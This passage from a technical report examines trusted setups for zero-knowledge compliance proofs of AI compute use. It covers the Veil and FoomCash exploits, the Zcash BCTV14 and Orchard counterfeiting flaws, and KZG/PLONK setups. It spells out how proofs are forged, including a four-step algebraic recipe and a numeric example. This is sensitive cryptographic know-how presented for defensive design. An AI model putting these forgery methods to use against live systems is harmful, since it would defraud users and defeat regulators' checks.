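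Participant totals that combine both phases can mislead, because the guarantee applies to each phase separately. A project with 200 participants in Phase 1 and three in Phase 2 depends on at least one of those three being honest. The Phase 2 count is therefore the one to request for a compliance circuit.

### Which rule changes need a new Phase 2

A key remains valid until the circuit's equations change, and any such change requires a new Phase 2. Public inputs can change with every proof. Operators with fleets of different sizes can share a key if the circuit has enough slots for the largest fleet.

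| Change | New Phase 2? |
|---|---|
| The limit rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | No, if the circuit has a few spare digits |
| The reporting period changes from a quarter to a month | No, the period is a public input |
| The operator buys more chips | No, until the empty slots run out |
| New chips use a different signature format | Yes, if the circuit checks the signatures; no, if the verifier checks them outside the proof |
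| An 8-bit operation now counts as half an operation | Yes, unless the circuit already takes separate counters and has the weights as public inputs |
| Somebody finds a mistake in the circuit | Yes |

Designers can avoid some of these ceremonies by making the numbers that the law might adjust, such as limits and weights, public inputs. A rule that needs new information, such as an exemption for operations spent on serving customers, would still require a new ceremony because the circuit would have to change to process that information.

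A mistake in the circuit is the worst case because the fix is urgent. Until the new key is ready, the operator must either report with a circuit everyone knows is faulty or not report at all.

The computation would cause little delay. The explainer estimates seven minutes for a Phase 2 turn with about two million equations, so 200 people taking turns would need about 23 hours, plus time for downloads and checks. Agreeing on the participants would probably take much longer, and an operator that disliked a new counting rule could postpone it by objecting to proposed participants.

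Every new ceremony also adds a chance of failure. If each one had an independent 1 percent chance that all its participants were dishonest or careless, the chance of at least one failure in 20 ceremonies would be about 18 percent.

### Veil and Foom

In February 2026, outsiders discovered that nobody had run Phase 2 for two blockchain applications. zkSecurity describes the exploits that followed as the first known against live zero-knowledge circuits.

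Veil Cash was a copy of Tornado Cash, a service that breaks the visible link between a deposit and a withdrawal. FoomCash was a lottery that used a similar method for its payouts. In both, users proved they were entitled to a payment without showing which deposit it came from. Each proof came with a number called a nullifier, which prevented anyone from collecting the same payment twice.

Both teams used snarkjs, which gives γ and δ the same placeholder value when it creates a new key. A Phase 2 contribution multiplies δ by a random number and leaves γ alone. iden3's documentation warns users not to put a key into production before it has at least one contribution, but neither team had made any, so γ/δ was still 1. The forgery described earlier then requires no secret, because C is −vk_x, which anyone can compute from public values.

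DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency applications, dates the Veil exploit to 20–21 February. Somebody made up 29 nullifiers, forged a proof for each, and withdrew 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) 29 times in a single transaction. This emptied the pool, which held 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,700.

Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) reports that the security firm Decurity then moved 2.025 ETH out of Veil's other pools before anyone could steal it, and gave it back. The person who had taken the 2.9 ETH later returned it too, for unclear reasons, and Veil said it had recovered everything. zkSecurity gives the loss as 2.9 ETH in its article, which is the correct figure for the exploit, but as 5 ETH in the summary. The summary may also count the ETH that Decurity rescued, which would bring the total to 4.925 ETH.

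FoomCash was a much bigger target and ran on two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. On 26 February, a zkSecurity team member known as duha used 10 forged proofs to take 99.97 percent of the tokens in its Base contract. Decurity took 99.99 percent of the tokens in the Ethereum contract with 30 forged proofs.

Some early reports, including QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026), called this an attack. zkSecurity says it was a rescue, though it was not a neutral observer because a colleague was involved. For Ethereum, the public record supports zkSecurity's account. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) identified the transaction in which Decurity returned the funds within hours. FoomCash paid Decurity a $100,000 fee.

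The Base money was closer to a prize, because in June 2025 FoomCash had publicly challenged hackers to take roughly $500,000 worth of tokens from that contract and promised that whoever succeeded would win them. According to Rekt, the team still asked duha to return 90 percent, then gave in after a public argument. duha kept tokens worth about $320,000.

Estimates of the total range from $1.4 million to $2.26 million. The sources agree on the number of tokens, about 24.3 trillion, so the estimates differ because they use different token prices. The highest estimate, which also appears in BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026), is the $1.84 million that FoomCash said it recovered plus the prize and the fee. It values a token on Ethereum about 40 percent higher than a token on Base. At the Base price for every token, the total is about $1.7 million, close to QuillAudits'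 $1.6 million. FoomCash itself lost only the prize and the fee, which together came to about $420,000.

Both keys were public, and anyone could have found the flaw by comparing two of their entries, yet the FoomCash challenge went unclaimed for eight months. Veil had paid for an audit, but the contract containing the key was outside its scope. zkSecurity admitted that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, because auditors often don't see how a client deploys its code. It said it would insist on reviewing deployment in future.

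After the exploits, zkSecurity asked the security firm Dedaub to search many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for contracts that stored the same point twice. Dedaub found a few, but none of the Groth16 verifiers with equal γ and δ held significant funds or had much recent activity. zkSecurity also found the pattern in a few public code repositories, including a teaching version of Tornado Cash that 248 users had starred. In March 2026, a proposed change to snarkjs (pull request 620) would have made the program stop with an error when a user tried to export a key with equal γ and δ or verify a proof against one.

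This check would have caught both cases, but it would not catch an operator that had run Phase 2 alone. A single contribution makes γ and δ different, which satisfies both the proposed check and iden3's minimum, but the operator still knows δ and can use it to forge proofs. Forged compliance proofs would be harder to discover than the forgeries at Veil and FoomCash, which anyone could make and which left money obviously missing, because only the operator could make them and nothing would go missing. A regulator therefore needs the full Phase 2 transcript and confirmation from the people named in it that they took part.

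## The Zcash counterfeiting flaw

Participants can carry out a ceremony correctly and still produce parameters that allow forgery. This happened to Zcash, which launched in October 2016 with payments that hide the amount and the people involved. The published procedure for generating its parameters contained a mistake. As a result, until March 2018, a public file contained everything an expert needed to create unlimited amounts of Zcash's coin, ZEC, without the trapdoor or help from anyone who had taken part in the ceremony.

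Zcash keeps its hidden payments in shielded pools. Each payment inside a pool comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the payer owned the coins and that the payment created no new ones. The first pool, Sprout, used a variant of Pinocchio called BCTV14, which, like Groth16, needs separate parameters for each circuit. Six people generated Sprout's parameters in 2016, each using an offline computer and transferring data on DVDs. There is no sign that they colluded or kept copies of their secret values, and the flaw would have been just as serious if all six had been honest.

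### Turning one valid proof into another

In BCTV14, as in Groth16, the public and private values serve as weights in sums of fixed polynomials. For one of these sums, the verifier computes the part that depends on the public values, and the operator supplies a curve point A for the part that depends on the private values. The verifier adds the two parts and uses only the total in its main checks.

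An operator could therefore try to cheat by putting something into A that cancels part of the verifier's contribution. To prevent this, the setup includes a secret number α, and the operator must send a second point, A′, that encodes α times the number in A. Since the operator doesn't know α, it can compute A′ only from points that the setup has multiplied by α. If the setup publishes such points only for the private values, the operator can't put anything else into A.

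BCTV14's recipe published these elements for the public inputs as well. The US National Vulnerability Database calls them "bypass elements" in *CVE-2019-7167 Detail* (2019). *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) showed that anyone with these elements and a valid proof for one set of public inputs can make a valid proof for any other set.

*The infinite inflation glitch*, an article about the flaw, gives the algebra. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the public inputs of a true statement, and y₁, y₂ and so on those of the false statement the forger wants to prove. Let aᵢ be the number hidden in the parameter point for input i. The forgery takes four steps:

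1. Obtain a valid proof for the true statement.
2. For each public input, add (xᵢ − yᵢ)·aᵢP to A.
3. For each public input, add (xᵢ − yᵢ)·αaᵢP to A′, using the bypass elements.
4. Leave the proof's other six points alone and present it with the false inputs.

When the verifier switches from x to y, its part of the sum changes, but the forger has changed A by the opposite amount. The total stays the same, so the main checks still pass. The check on A′ also passes, because A′ is still α times A.

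Suppose an operator has used 1.3×10²⁵ operations and the limit is 10²⁵. It first makes an honest proof that its total is below 2×10²⁵. It then has to change the limit in that proof from 20 to 10, in units of 10²⁴. Let the arithmetic be modulo 101, with α = 4, a hidden number of 6 for the limit and a constant term of 2. Suppose the honest proof has 30 inside A. It then has 4 × 30 = 120, which is 19 modulo 101, inside A′.

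| | Honest proof, limit 20 | Forged proof, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's part | 2 + 20 × 6 = 122, or 21 | 2 + 10 × 6 = 62 |
| Number in A | 30 | 30 + 10 × 6 = 90 |
| Total | 21 + 30 = 51 | 62 + 90 = 152, or 51 |
| Number in A′ | 19 | 19 + 10 × 24 = 259, or 57 |

The 24 in the last row is α times 6, which the recipe published as a point. The result is correct because 4 × 90 = 360, which is 57 modulo 101. Without the published point, the operator could still have changed A but could not have computed the matching A′.

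The true statement doesn't have to resemble the false one. An operator could start with a proof about invented chips that did no work, then substitute the keys and the commitment of its real fleet. The forger also doesn't need to know the private values behind the original proof, so a regulator that had received one honest proof could have turned it into a proof about any other fleet.

### Why reviewers missed it

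The bypass elements had no function in making or checking proofs, so software that included them passed every ordinary test. According to *The infinite inflation glitch*, some implementations left them out to save storage and were safe by accident.

A security proof would probably have exposed the problem, because it would have had to show that an attacker holding every published point still couldn't cheat. BCTV14 had no full proof of its own. Gabizon's later proof worked only if the bypass elements were removed and the circuit's polynomials met a further condition.

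Parno (2015) had already found a different flaw in the same variant, described in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*. The variant's designers had changed Pinocchio to save the verifier some work. Pinocchio's verifier computed the public part of all three sums, but the variant's verifier computed the public part of only one and left the rest to the operator. The designers justified this change with a lemma they did not prove, and the lemma was false. The protocol had appeared in a technical report but not in the peer-reviewed version of the paper.

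Parno's counterexample was a tiny circuit that multiplies its inputs. The correct output is 20 for inputs 1, 2 and 10, and 40 for inputs 1, 10 and 4. But the proof for the first set also passed for the second set with an output of 20. The verifier's sum depended on the last two inputs only through 3 times the second plus 4 times the third, which is 46 in both cases. Parno confirmed that libsnark, a widely used software library, accepted the false result after he turned off one of its optimisations. The fix was to add equations to the circuit so that different inputs could no longer give the same sum.

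This remedy left the bypass elements in place. They were visible in Parno's note, which printed the original and modified parameters side by side. The modified protocol needed extra points for the two sums that the operator had taken over, but not for the third, whose public part the verifier still computed. The recipe had extended all three lists in the same way. Because the flaw was that the operator had too many points, a reader checking whether it had enough to make a proof would have found nothing wrong.

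The ceremony's checks couldn't catch the flaw, because they confirmed that the participants had computed the specified points, and those points included the bypass elements. The ceremony also made the flaw easier to exploit, because its public transcript contained the bypass elements an attacker would have needed.

### Eight months of secrecy

Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk for the next day. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that only four people knew at first: Gabizon, the cryptographer Sean Bowe, the chief executive Zooko Wilcox and his brother Nathan. All the ZEC in existence was worth more than $1 billion at the time.

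The company took the transcript offline and claimed to have deleted it by accident. It later admitted that this was a cover story, in a statement quoted in Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019). *The infinite inflation glitch* still describes the deletion as accidental.

The four waited for Sapling, an upgrade already in preparation, which replaced BCTV14 with Groth16 and new parameters. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018 and removed the flaw, apparently without anyone outside the group noticing. The company then rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs and published it again. For about eight months, however, outsiders couldn't check the 2016 ceremony unless they had already downloaded the transcript.

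On 13 November the company warned the teams behind Komodo and Horizen, two other cryptocurrencies that relied on the same parameters. It told the public on 5 February 2019. It had not warned some smaller projects, and one of them, Bitcoin Private, was apparently still vulnerable that day. Wilcox told Hackett that the company had wanted to protect most of the money at risk before telling more people.

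A compliance regime would face a harder version of this problem. The four people at Zcash had a strong interest in fixing the flaw because counterfeiting would have ruined their currency. An operator that discovered a similar flaw in its proof system could benefit from keeping it secret. A regulator that discovered one would have to decide whether to warn the operators, who could use the warning to cheat until a fix was ready.

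### Was it used?

The company found no evidence of counterfeiting but conceded that it couldn't be certain. It had seen no unusually large transfers, and it argued that very few people had the expertise to find the flaw. *The infinite inflation glitch* adds that hardly anyone had downloaded the transcript before the company removed it.

None of this is conclusive. A careful forger would have avoided large transfers and would have needed only one download. The argument from expertise is reasonable for a cryptocurrency whose likely attackers were thieves, but would be weaker for a compliance proof, because a state that wanted to evade a treaty could assign its own cryptographers to look for a flaw.

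Better evidence comes from the amounts that enter and leave each pool, which are public even though payments inside the pool are secret. Under a rule called the turnstile, Zcash's computers keep a running balance for each pool and reject any transaction that would make that balance negative. ZODL, one of the currency's development groups, explains the rule in its guide *What is the turnstile in Zcash?*

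Suppose 1,000 coins have entered a pool and 400 have left, so the balance is 600. If a forger creates 5,000 coins inside the pool, nobody can see them, but the forger can withdraw at most 600. After that, every withdrawal fails, including those by honest owners. The turnstile therefore protects the total supply, but people who still have coins in the pool bear the loss.

Sprout has accepted no deposits since November 2020, and it still held about 25,424 ZEC in March 2026. Withdrawals had therefore not exceeded deposits, so no one had withdrawn enough counterfeit ZEC to empty the pool. A forger could still have taken a smaller amount that belonged to owners who had lost their keys or hadn't moved their money. The shortage would appear only if those owners tried to withdraw it.

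### What could play this role for compute

The turnstile works because it doesn't depend on the proofs. It tracks the coins entering and leaving the pool, which must be consistent with the proofs, and it reveals little because it needs only totals. Computing has no exact equivalent, because operations don't move in and out of a data centre the way coins move in and out of a pool. But electricity does enter a data centre, and it limits how many operations the chips can perform.

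An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 10,000 chips in the running example draw up to 7 megawatts. At the example's speed, they use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, but at their peak 16-bit rate they would need only about 1.9. If a meter showed that the chips had used less than 1.9 gigawatt-hours in a quarter, the operator would have complied even if its proof were forged.

A higher reading wouldn't show a violation, because chips can draw power without doing much useful arithmetic. Running all 10,000 chips at full power for 90 days would take about 15 gigawatt-hours. If an operator used that much and presented a proof that it had stayed below 10²⁵, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. A meter reading can clear an operator or raise suspicion, but it can't trigger an automatic rejection as the turnstile can.

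Counting the chips gives a looser upper bound. At peak rate for a whole quarter, 10,000 H100s could perform 7.8×10²⁵ operations, nearly eight times the limit of 10²⁵, so the count does little to show that a fleet of this size stayed under the limit. It would be enough for a fleet of fewer than about 1,280 chips, which couldn't reach the limit in 90 days. For larger fleets, the count is mainly useful for finding chips missing from the list of public keys.

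An inspector could test the proof more directly by picking 100 chips at random after receiving it and asking the operator to open their signed commitments. A fleet at the limit averages 10²¹ operations per chip, while one that performed 1.3×10²⁵ operations averages 1.3×10²¹. If the counters differ from chip to chip by about 20 percent, the average of 100 is accurate to about 2 percent, so the inspector would easily notice the 30 percent excess. The operator would reveal 1 percent of its counters. If a small part of the fleet did most of the work, the inspector would need a larger sample.

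Sampling detects a forged proof but relies on the same counters, so it can't detect a chip that counts wrongly. Electricity readings could reveal both problems, provided the operator doesn't control the meter and has no undeclared source of power.

### Orchard: a flaw without a setup

Zcash's later Orchard pool, which opened in May 2022, uses Halo 2, a proof system that needs no ceremony because its commitments rely on public curve points without a trapdoor. Four years later, Orchard turned out to have a counterfeiting flaw as serious as Sprout's.

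Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working for the Zcash development group Shielded Labs, found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that the circuit was supposed to check a multiplication on an elliptic curve, but a missing constraint meant that a cheat could enter false values and still pass the check. According to the data company Bitquery, the gap was in the part of the circuit that prevents people from spending the same coin twice. Hornby wrote a working exploit and used it to create counterfeit ZEC on a private test network.

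The compliance circuit could fail in the same way. For example, its programmers might forget to check that the lowest of the 84 digits that represent the gap between the limit and the total is 0 or 1. An operator that exceeded the limit by 3×10²⁴ could then set that digit to −3×10²⁴ and all the others to 0. The digits would add up to the correct negative gap, and the remaining 83 checks would pass. Even an honest setup would not prevent this, because the proof would be valid for the faulty circuit.

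Such mistakes are hard to find by testing. In a June 2026 audit of Orchard, zkSecurity noted that an honest prover always enters consistent values, so a missing constraint makes no difference until somebody cheats.

The developers quickly disabled Orchard with an emergency update on 2 June and followed with a corrected circuit the next day, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). Wilcox and colleagues give slightly earlier dates for the fix. ZEC lost more than 40 percent of its value within two days of the disclosure, although nobody had found a counterfeit coin.

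Wilcox and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the flaw earlier, partly because leading cryptographers had missed it for years, but said users shouldn't have to rely on that judgement. Bitquery searched the public record and found no trace of counterfeiting, but said this didn't prove that none had occurred. The argument that few people had the skill to find such a flaw was also weaker than in 2018, since one researcher with a new AI model had found this one in a day.

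Cryptography can't show whether anyone exploited the flaw, because a proof that exploited the missing constraint looks like any other. In March 2026, a researcher discovered a different Zcash bug, which had caused some of the network's computers to skip the check on Sprout proofs in new blocks since July 2020. *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that this bug could have let invalid proofs through, but the proofs remained on record. Anyone could run the correct check on all of them, and every one passed, so the developers could say with confidence that nobody had used this bug.

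Counterfeiting was even easier to detect in Bitcoin in 2010, when somebody created 184 billion false coins. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports that people noticed at once because Bitcoin's amounts are public.

### Ironwood

On 28 July 2026, Zcash opened a replacement pool called Ironwood and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. Every coin that leaves Orchard now has to pass the turnstile. Two days later, according to the investment firm Galaxy, Ironwood held more than 410,000 ZEC and about 3.29 million remained in Orchard.

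The turnstile counts coins but doesn't check whether they are genuine, so ZODL goes too far in saying that it will let genuine coins through and leave any counterfeits stranded. A commenter on the disclosure pointed out that a forger who moved quickly could get counterfeit coins into the new pool before honest owners moved theirs. The honest owners would then be left stranded. The turnstile does guarantee that the total in circulation is correct, which Wilcox described as Ironwood's main purpose, according to MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*.

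Ironwood uses the corrected Orchard circuit with small changes, so its developers also had to show that no similar mistake remained. They used formal verification, in which people or AI models write a mathematical proof that the circuit enforces its specification and a simple program checks every step. AI had made this practical. The developers said it had cut the work from years to weeks.

A checked theorem is useful only to the extent that it describes the real circuit. During its one-week audit in June, zkSecurity wrote an early proof of this kind for the whole Orchard circuit. The proof gave the auditors high confidence, but they had translated the circuit by hand with AI assistance and had no automatic way to confirm that the translation was faithful. One hashing component was translated incorrectly. The original could give a wrong result for an empty message, but the AI's version didn't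 allow empty messages, so the proof succeeded despite the fault. This did no harm because Orchard never hashes an empty message. zkSecurity began work on a translation that a program could compare with the deployed equations.

### Which lessons concern the setup

The four recent failures in this report had different causes, and a sound ceremony would have prevented only one of them.

| Failure | Cause | Would a sound ceremony have prevented it? | Would a transparent system have prevented it? |
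|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout, found in 2018 | The recipe published too many points | No | Yes, it has no secret-dependent points to publish |
| Veil and FoomCash, 2026 | Nobody ran Phase 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Sprout, found in March 2026 | Software skipped the check | No | No |
| Orchard, found in May 2026 | The circuit lacked a constraint | No | No |

The 2018 flaw means that a regulator using a system with a setup needs a security proof as well as an honest ceremony. The proof must cover every point an attacker can see, including those in the transcript, and the regulator must check that the files contain no other points. For Groth16, the proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues covers attackers who took part in the ceremony and saw everything in it. A regulator that commissioned a modified version of Groth16 to save some computation would lose that assurance, just as Pinocchio's security proof did not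 carry over to BCTV14.

Circuit mistakes threaten every proof system equally, so choosing a STARK to avoid a ceremony wouldn't reduce them. The compliance circuit only adds up counters and compares the total with a limit, which is much simpler to specify and verify than a private payment. Independent software for checking proofs also helps. Zebra, a second program for running the Zcash network, never had the March 2026 bug and would have rejected a block containing an invalid Sprout proof.

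A compliance operator could also recover from a flaw more easily than Zcash could. Orchard's coins belong to many anonymous people, and nobody can make them all prove their past payments again. An operator could use its saved counters to prove every past quarter's statements again with corrected parameters or a corrected circuit. The chips' signed commitments would prevent it from changing the counters, provided the commitments didn't depend on the faulty setup. The law would have to require operators to keep the counters, and the random numbers used in the commitments, for as long as the old reports matter.

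## KZG: one setup for many circuits

With Groth16, every correction to a circuit requires another Phase 2 ceremony. Proof systems built on KZG commitments avoid this, because their setup produces only a list of powers of τ, and anyone can derive a circuit's verification key from that list without a secret. One ceremony can therefore serve every operator and every later version of the rules, up to a maximum circuit size. But anyone who learned τ could forge proofs for every circuit that relies on the setup.

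### Committing to many values at once

*Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010) introduced the KZG commitment. Suppose the operator wants to commit to p(X) = X² + 3X + 5, with τ = 10 and arithmetic modulo 101. The SRS contains P, τP and τ²P, so the operator adds five copies of P, three of τP and one of τ²P. The sum encodes p(τ) = 5 + 30 + 100 = 135, which is 34 modulo 101, but the operator never learns that number.

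Openings work as described earlier. To prove that p(2) = 15, the operator divides X² + 3X − 10 by X − 2 to get X + 5, then sends τP + 5P.

The commitment is a single curve point whatever the polynomial's degree, and so is the proof of a value. Kate and colleagues note that hash tree proofs, by comparison, get longer as the number of values grows. To commit to 10,000 counters, the operator finds the polynomial that equals the first counter at one agreed point, the second at another, and so on. A polynomial of degree d requires powers up to τᵈ, so the length of the SRS limits how much data one commitment can hold.

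The commitment is binding under a stronger assumption than the hardness of discrete logarithms, namely that nobody who has only the SRS can find a number c together with the point P/(τ + c). An operator who could prove two different values, y and y′, at the same z could find such a pair. Subtracting the proof point for y′ from the one for y and dividing by y′ − y gives P/(τ − z), which is the required point for c = −z.

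### How PLONK proves a circuit

The best-known proof system of this kind is PLONK, from Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*. Gabizon had found the Zcash flaw the year before. PLONK describes a circuit as a list of gates, each with a left input a, a right input b and an output c that must satisfy

q_L·a + q_R·b + q_O·c + q_M·ab + q_C = 0

The five q values are public numbers that determine what the gate does. The compliance circuit can manage with these gates, all with q_C = 0:

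| Purpose | q_L | q_R | q_O | q_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers: a + b = c | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Add a binary digit worth 2ⁱ: a + 2ⁱb = c | 1 | 2ⁱ | −1 | 0 |
| Check that a digit is 0 or 1, with a and b the same digit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The operator collects the left inputs in one polynomial, a(X), whose value at the i-th agreed point is the left input of gate i. It does the same for the right inputs and the outputs. The q values also become polynomials. For n gates, the agreed points are the n numbers whose n-th power is 1, so Xⁿ − 1 is zero at all of them. Every gate is therefore correct exactly when the left side of the equation, written with these polynomials, is a multiple of Xⁿ − 1.

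The operator commits to its polynomials and to the quotient, and a hash of the commitments determines a random point z. The operator then opens the polynomials at z, and the verifier checks the equation with those values. If the polynomials didn't satisfy the equation, the check could pass at only a few million of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible values of z.

The gate equations don't connect one gate to another, so a cheating operator could use 0 for a digit when checking that the digit is 0 or 1, then use a different number when adding up the counter. PLONK prevents this by numbering every position in the circuit and checking that positions hold the same value where they should.

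Suppose positions 1 and 2 should match and contain v₁ and v₂. After the operator has committed to them, the hash function produces two random numbers, β and γ. The verifier needs to know that these products are equal:

(v₁ + β + γ)(v₂ + 2β + γ) and (v₁ + 2β + γ)(v₂ + β + γ)

The second product swaps the position numbers 1 and 2. The difference between the products is β(v₁ − v₂), so they are equal only if v₁ = v₂ or β = 0. With β = 2 and γ = 3, both products are 168 when both values are 7, but they are 180 and 182 when the values are 7 and 8. For the whole circuit, the operator commits to a polynomial that records the running product, and the verifier checks it at random points.

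Opening a(X) at z would reveal a number that depends on the counters. The operator hides it by first adding a random multiple of Xⁿ − 1 to a(X), which changes the value at z but not at any gate.

In the running example, each chip needs 73 gates to check its digits, 72 to add them up and one to add the counter to the total. For 10,000 chips, that is about 1.46 million gates, which designers would normally round up to 2²¹, or 2.1 million. Linking the counters to the chips could push the circuit above that size. Gabizon and colleagues proved circuits of over a million gates in under 23 seconds on a tablet computer, so an operator that reports quarterly has ample time to produce each proof.

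Groth16 still needs less computation and produces smaller proofs. The PLONK paper estimates that PLONK needs 1.1 times as much curve arithmetic for a circuit with only multiplications and 2.25 times as much when additions are twice as common as multiplications. A PLONK proof contains nine curve points and seven numbers, which take up about 650 bytes on a widely used curve, compared with about 190 for Groth16. Neither difference matters much for four reports a year.

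### A verification key without a ceremony

PLONK's verification key contains eight commitments for each circuit, five to the q polynomials and three to polynomials that describe the connections between gates. The only other point the key needs is τQ, which comes from the SRS. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (2021) explains that adapting a universal SRS to a circuit requires no secret.

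A regulator can therefore compute the eight points from the published circuit and compare them with the operator's. If the operator had left out the check against the limit, some of the points would differ. PLONK has no Phase 2, so Veil and FoomCash could not have made the mistake of omitting it. When a counting rule changes, both sides compute a new key without a new ceremony, so the operator can't delay the rule by objecting to ceremony participants.

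*Marlin* (Chiesa, Hu and colleagues, 2019) achieves the same by describing the circuit differently. It uses equations like Groth16's, each of which can multiply one long sum by another, and encodes their coefficients in polynomials that anyone can commit to using the SRS. Gabizon and colleagues estimated that PLONK needs about half as much curve arithmetic for circuits of equal size, but that Marlin may be faster when long sums are common. The compliance circuit has many long sums, so a designer would have to test both.

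Marlin's SRS depends on a second secret, γ. *Benchmarking the Setup of Updatable zk-SNARKs*, by Baghery, Mertens and Sedaghat, showed that someone could generate parameters that pass the checks without knowing γ, by hashing to a random curve point. The usual proof of subversion zero knowledge then fails. The paper fixes this by adding one point to the SRS. PLONK's SRS depends only on τ, so it doesn't need this change.

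### Adding a contribution later

Under the updatable model that Groth and colleagues proposed in 2018, anyone can contribute to a KZG setup at any time by multiplying τ by a new secret factor, as in a Phase 1 turn, and publishing a proof that they did so correctly. The setup is secure as long as at least one contributor, early or late, is honest. A regulator that suspects the original participants can therefore contribute itself and rely on every proof made afterwards.

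Groth16 loses this flexibility once Phase 2 starts, because the circuit's points combine several powers of τ in one sum. If a new contribution doubled τ, a point encoding τ + τ² would have to be replaced by one encoding 2τ + 4τ², which nobody can compute from the sum alone. Changing τ therefore means repeating Phase 2.

An update doesn't make proofs under the old SRS more trustworthy. Suppose an operator secretly knows τ, reports every quarter in 2027 and 2028, and then the regulator contributes at the start of 2029. The operator can't forge new reports, but the eight old ones are as doubtful as before. To resolve that doubt, the regulator would have to demand new proofs of the same statements under the new SRS. It would also have to reject any further proof made under the old SRS, even one dated before the update.

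Khoshakhlagh (2025) showed in *Revisiting Simulation Extractability in the Updatable Setting* that an attacker can reuse or alter proofs across related versions of an SRS, a problem that existing security definitions had overlooked. A sensible precaution is for the operator to sign each proof together with the reporting period and a hash of the SRS, so that an outsider cannot pass off an altered proof as the operator's.

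### Which public setups are large enough

Ethereum's ceremony, completed in 2023, is by far the largest. *On the death of the trusted setup*, a developer's blog post, counts 141,416 participants and recommends the resulting SRS for any circuit that fits. But Ethereum needed the SRS for a narrow purpose. Blockworks' *Union completes trusted setup to pave the way for trustless cross-chain DeFi* describes that purpose as data availability for rollups, which are networks that process transactions elsewhere and publish their data on Ethereum. The ceremony produced four lists of powers, and the longest has only 32,768.

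At 146 gates per chip, that is enough for about 220 chips. With PLONK as Gabizon and colleagues published it, it is enough for about 110 chips, because the protocol needs slightly more powers than gates and the number of gates is normally a power of two.

Two older setups contain many more powers. One is from the Ignition ceremony, which the company Aztec ran in 2019 and early 2020 and which produced about 100 million powers. The other is from the open-ended Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony, the source of the 54-contribution file that snarkjs users download.

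| Setup | Contributions | Curve | Largest PLONK circuit | Does the running example fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 141,416 | BLS12-381 | 2¹⁴ or 2¹⁵ gates, depending on the variant | No |
| Aztec Ignition | 176 | BN254 | 2²⁶ gates (67 million) | Yes |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau, snarkjs file | 54 | BN254 | 2²⁸ gates (268 million) | Yes |

An operator could still use Ethereum's SRS by splitting its fleet across several proofs. At least 45 proofs would each cover up to about 220 chips and give a hiding commitment to a subtotal. One more proof would compare the sum of the subtotals with the limit. Linking the counters to the chips would require more gates and so more proofs. Splitting the fleet is feasible for quarterly reports, but it makes the circuits more complicated, and the Orchard flaw showed how much damage one missing constraint can do.

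Nobody can extend Ethereum's list to 2 million powers without knowing τ. Nor can anyone combine its participants' contributions with Ignition's longer list, because the two use different curves. Shortening a list is easy. For example, the first 2.1 million powers of Ignition's SRS are themselves a valid SRS.

### Reusing a ceremony run by strangers

An operator and a regulator could agree to use Ignition's SRS unchanged. Its participants finished in January 2020, before any of the compute thresholds discussed earlier existed, so they can't have joined to evade one. Reuse also avoids months of argument about who should take part in a new setup. Other people already rely on the SRS to protect money, and a thief who knew τ would have had good reason to steal it. This is weak evidence that no state knows τ, because a state might keep the secret for something more valuable than theft.

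The main objection is that neither side can name a participant it trusts. A regulator doesn't know whether the operator's government had people among the 176, or has since approached someone who kept a copy of their secret. The regulator needs only one participant to have been honest, but it may have no particular reason to believe that any given one was.

*On the death of the trusted setup* argues that with more than 141,000 participants, relying on one of them being honest is practically the same as relying on nobody. So many independent people are very unlikely to have all colluded, but contributions are not necessarily independent. One person can make several, and if many contributors used the same web page, a fault in its random number generator could expose all their factors. The ceremony's organisers did get an outside review of a software library and the specification, which is described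 in *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*.

A shared SRS is also a more valuable target, because a leak of Ignition's τ would affect every compliance circuit and other application that used its SRS.

Most regulators would probably do best to start from an existing SRS and add their own contribution. The explainer *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* recommends updating parameters before reusing them. Even a regulator that fails to destroy its secret factor is no worse off than if it had used the existing SRS unchanged. An operator and a regulator that accept the SRS unchanged rely entirely on people they have never met, which seems hard to justify when an update takes minutes.

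### Checking the SRS

A contribution helps only if the SRS in use includes it. Powers of Tau's designers reported in 2017 that checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a circuit with 2²¹ multiplication gates, about the size of the running example. At that rate, checking Ignition's 176 updates one after another would take almost a week. The designers expected the coordinator and interested outsiders to do this checking, not individual users.

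*Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) argues that this is unsafe and that either every user or every participant must check the final SRS. For a compliance proof, the operator and the regulator have different reasons to check it.

The operator has reason to check the parameters because malformed ones could leak its counters, as in the Sudoku attack. It only has to confirm that the parameter list consists of consecutive powers of one number.

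This test isn't enough for the regulator. Suppose the operator runs the website from which the regulator downloads the SRS, and replaces the file with powers of a τ it chose. The new list is well formed, so it passes the test. The regulator can detect the substitution only by following the chain of update proofs and confirming that the chain ends at the downloaded SRS.

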